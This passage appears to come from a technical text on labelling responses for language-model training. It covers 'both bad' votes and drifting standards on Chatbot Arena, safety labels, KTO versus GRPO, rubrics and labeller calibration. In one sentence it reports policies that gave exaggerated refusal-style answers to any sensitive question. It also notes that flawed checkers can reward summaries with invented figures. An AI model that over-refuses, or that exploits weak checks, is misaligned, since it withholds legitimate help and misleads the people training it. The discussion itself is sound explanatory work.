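When voters reject both responses, a trainer can exclude both from the examples to imitate and set the prompt aside for more sampling or for an editor. The vote doesn't show what was wrong with the responses. When a voter instead picks one response, the vote doesn't show whether the other was also good enough.

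### A pass mark that moves

Voters' standards on Chatbot Arena changed over time. Chen and colleagues measured this using about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The rankings were much steadier. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. The additional "both bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same. Some answers that would have won a comparison in 2023 would therefore have been judged bad in 2024.

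Harder prompts could produce the same trend, but controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty barely changed it. The trend also appeared when the researchers compared votes from the same network address over time. The data contain no text, so the researchers cannot rule out every change in what people asked. The data also don't show whether voters wanted more or noticed more mistakes.

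A developer who pools pass-or-fail labels from different years may therefore be mixing different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest having people keep judging a fixed set of reference pairs. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for a model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. This keeps the standard constant, although a developer may prefer the new standard if users' needs have changed.

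### Labels for safety

For the safety comparisons in *Llama 2*, Meta's labellers also recorded whether both responses were safe, both were unsafe, or only the preferred one was safe. A preferred response could therefore still be labelled unsafe.

A pair of unsafe responses is easier to repair than most groups in which every response fails, because a developer usually knows what an acceptable response looks like. They can write a refusal, or sample one with a system prompt that asks for it, and rank it above both unsafe responses. There is no standard replacement like this for a bad news summary. Careless use of this remedy can also cause problems, as Bai and colleagues found when some of their policies gave exaggerated answers to any sensitive question.

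### Good-or-bad labels without pairs

Some methods train on judgements of single responses instead of comparisons. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO, uses responses labelled good or bad. It raises the probability of good responses relative to the starting model and lowers that of bad ones.

KTO can therefore update the policy from a group in which every response fails, while GRPO with pass-or-fail scores makes no update. But KTO's update only moves probability away from the failures. Suppose 1% of a policy's summaries are acceptable, and the bad summaries in a group are of kinds that make up 8% of the policy's output. If training cuts that 8% to 2% and spreads the difference over all other summaries in proportion to their current probabilities, the share of acceptable summaries rises only from 1% to about 1.07%.

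Single labels have a larger advantage when good responses exist for other prompts. An accurate summary of one article and four inaccurate summaries of another can together show that invented figures are bad. Comparisons within each prompt could not show this. But if every response to every prompt fails, the labels are all the same. The developer then knows that the policy is failing, but the labels provide no evidence about which feature is responsible.

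### Checkers and rubrics

Where no program can check a response, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model checks one at a time. A rubric for the factory article might ask whether the summary

- contains only figures that appear in the article,
- gives the month of the closure,
- gives the reason for it.

Summary A meets the second and third criteria but fails the first. If the developer adds up the points, the summary gets two out of three, which could look like a pass. To prevent this, the developer can make the first criterion compulsory, so that a summary with an invented figure fails regardless of its total.

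A rubric also shows which requirement every candidate missed. The developer can then ask an editor to remove the figure, or add an instruction to the prompt and sample again. A checker that reports only whether the final answer is correct gives less guidance, but it can confirm when further sampling or a longer prefix has produced a correct answer.

The training method has to preserve the judgement of whether a response is good enough. If a developer uses rubric totals as GRPO rewards, the best of four failing summaries again gets a positive advantage. The developer has to apply the pass mark outside that calculation, for example to decide which groups to use or which responses to imitate.

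### Labellers who use the scale differently

Suppose two labellers rate the same four summaries. One gives them 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the other gives them 4, 3, 3 and 2. They agree on the ranking and the gaps between scores, but with a pass mark of 3, the first labeller passes one summary and the second passes three.

Subtracting each labeller's average would make their ratings identical but would also remove the level the developer wanted. It is better to have both labellers rate some of the same reference responses and estimate how strict each one is. Whitfill and Slocum faced a related problem with amounts of money, and divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. This corrects for people who name larger sums, but it can also hide a real difference if one labeller saw pairs with larger improvements.

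People also disagree about comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was only moderate before cleaning, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues dropped outlying judgements, pairs with widely differing judgements and pairs with no overall preference. Because they removed disagreements, the higher figure applies to the pairs they kept and is weak evidence of how well people agree in general.

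### What the judge has to know

A labeller who has not read the factory article may find 400 job losses plausible. They could give Summary A the highest rating, and a model trained on that rating would learn that the summary is good enough. Asking for an absolute judgement gives the labeller no new information about the factory.

HelpSteer2-Preference told labellers to search the internet when they were unsure whether an answer was correct. Searching helps with public facts, but it cannot show what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. A summary that omits the reason for the closure might be enough for someone who needs only the date but useless to an investor. Voters on Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so they usually know what they wanted, though they may not know whether the answer is true.

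Programs have a similar limitation, as Hou's format-only checker showed. Summary A would also pass under a rubric that omits the criterion about invented figures, and every later round of training would count it as a success.
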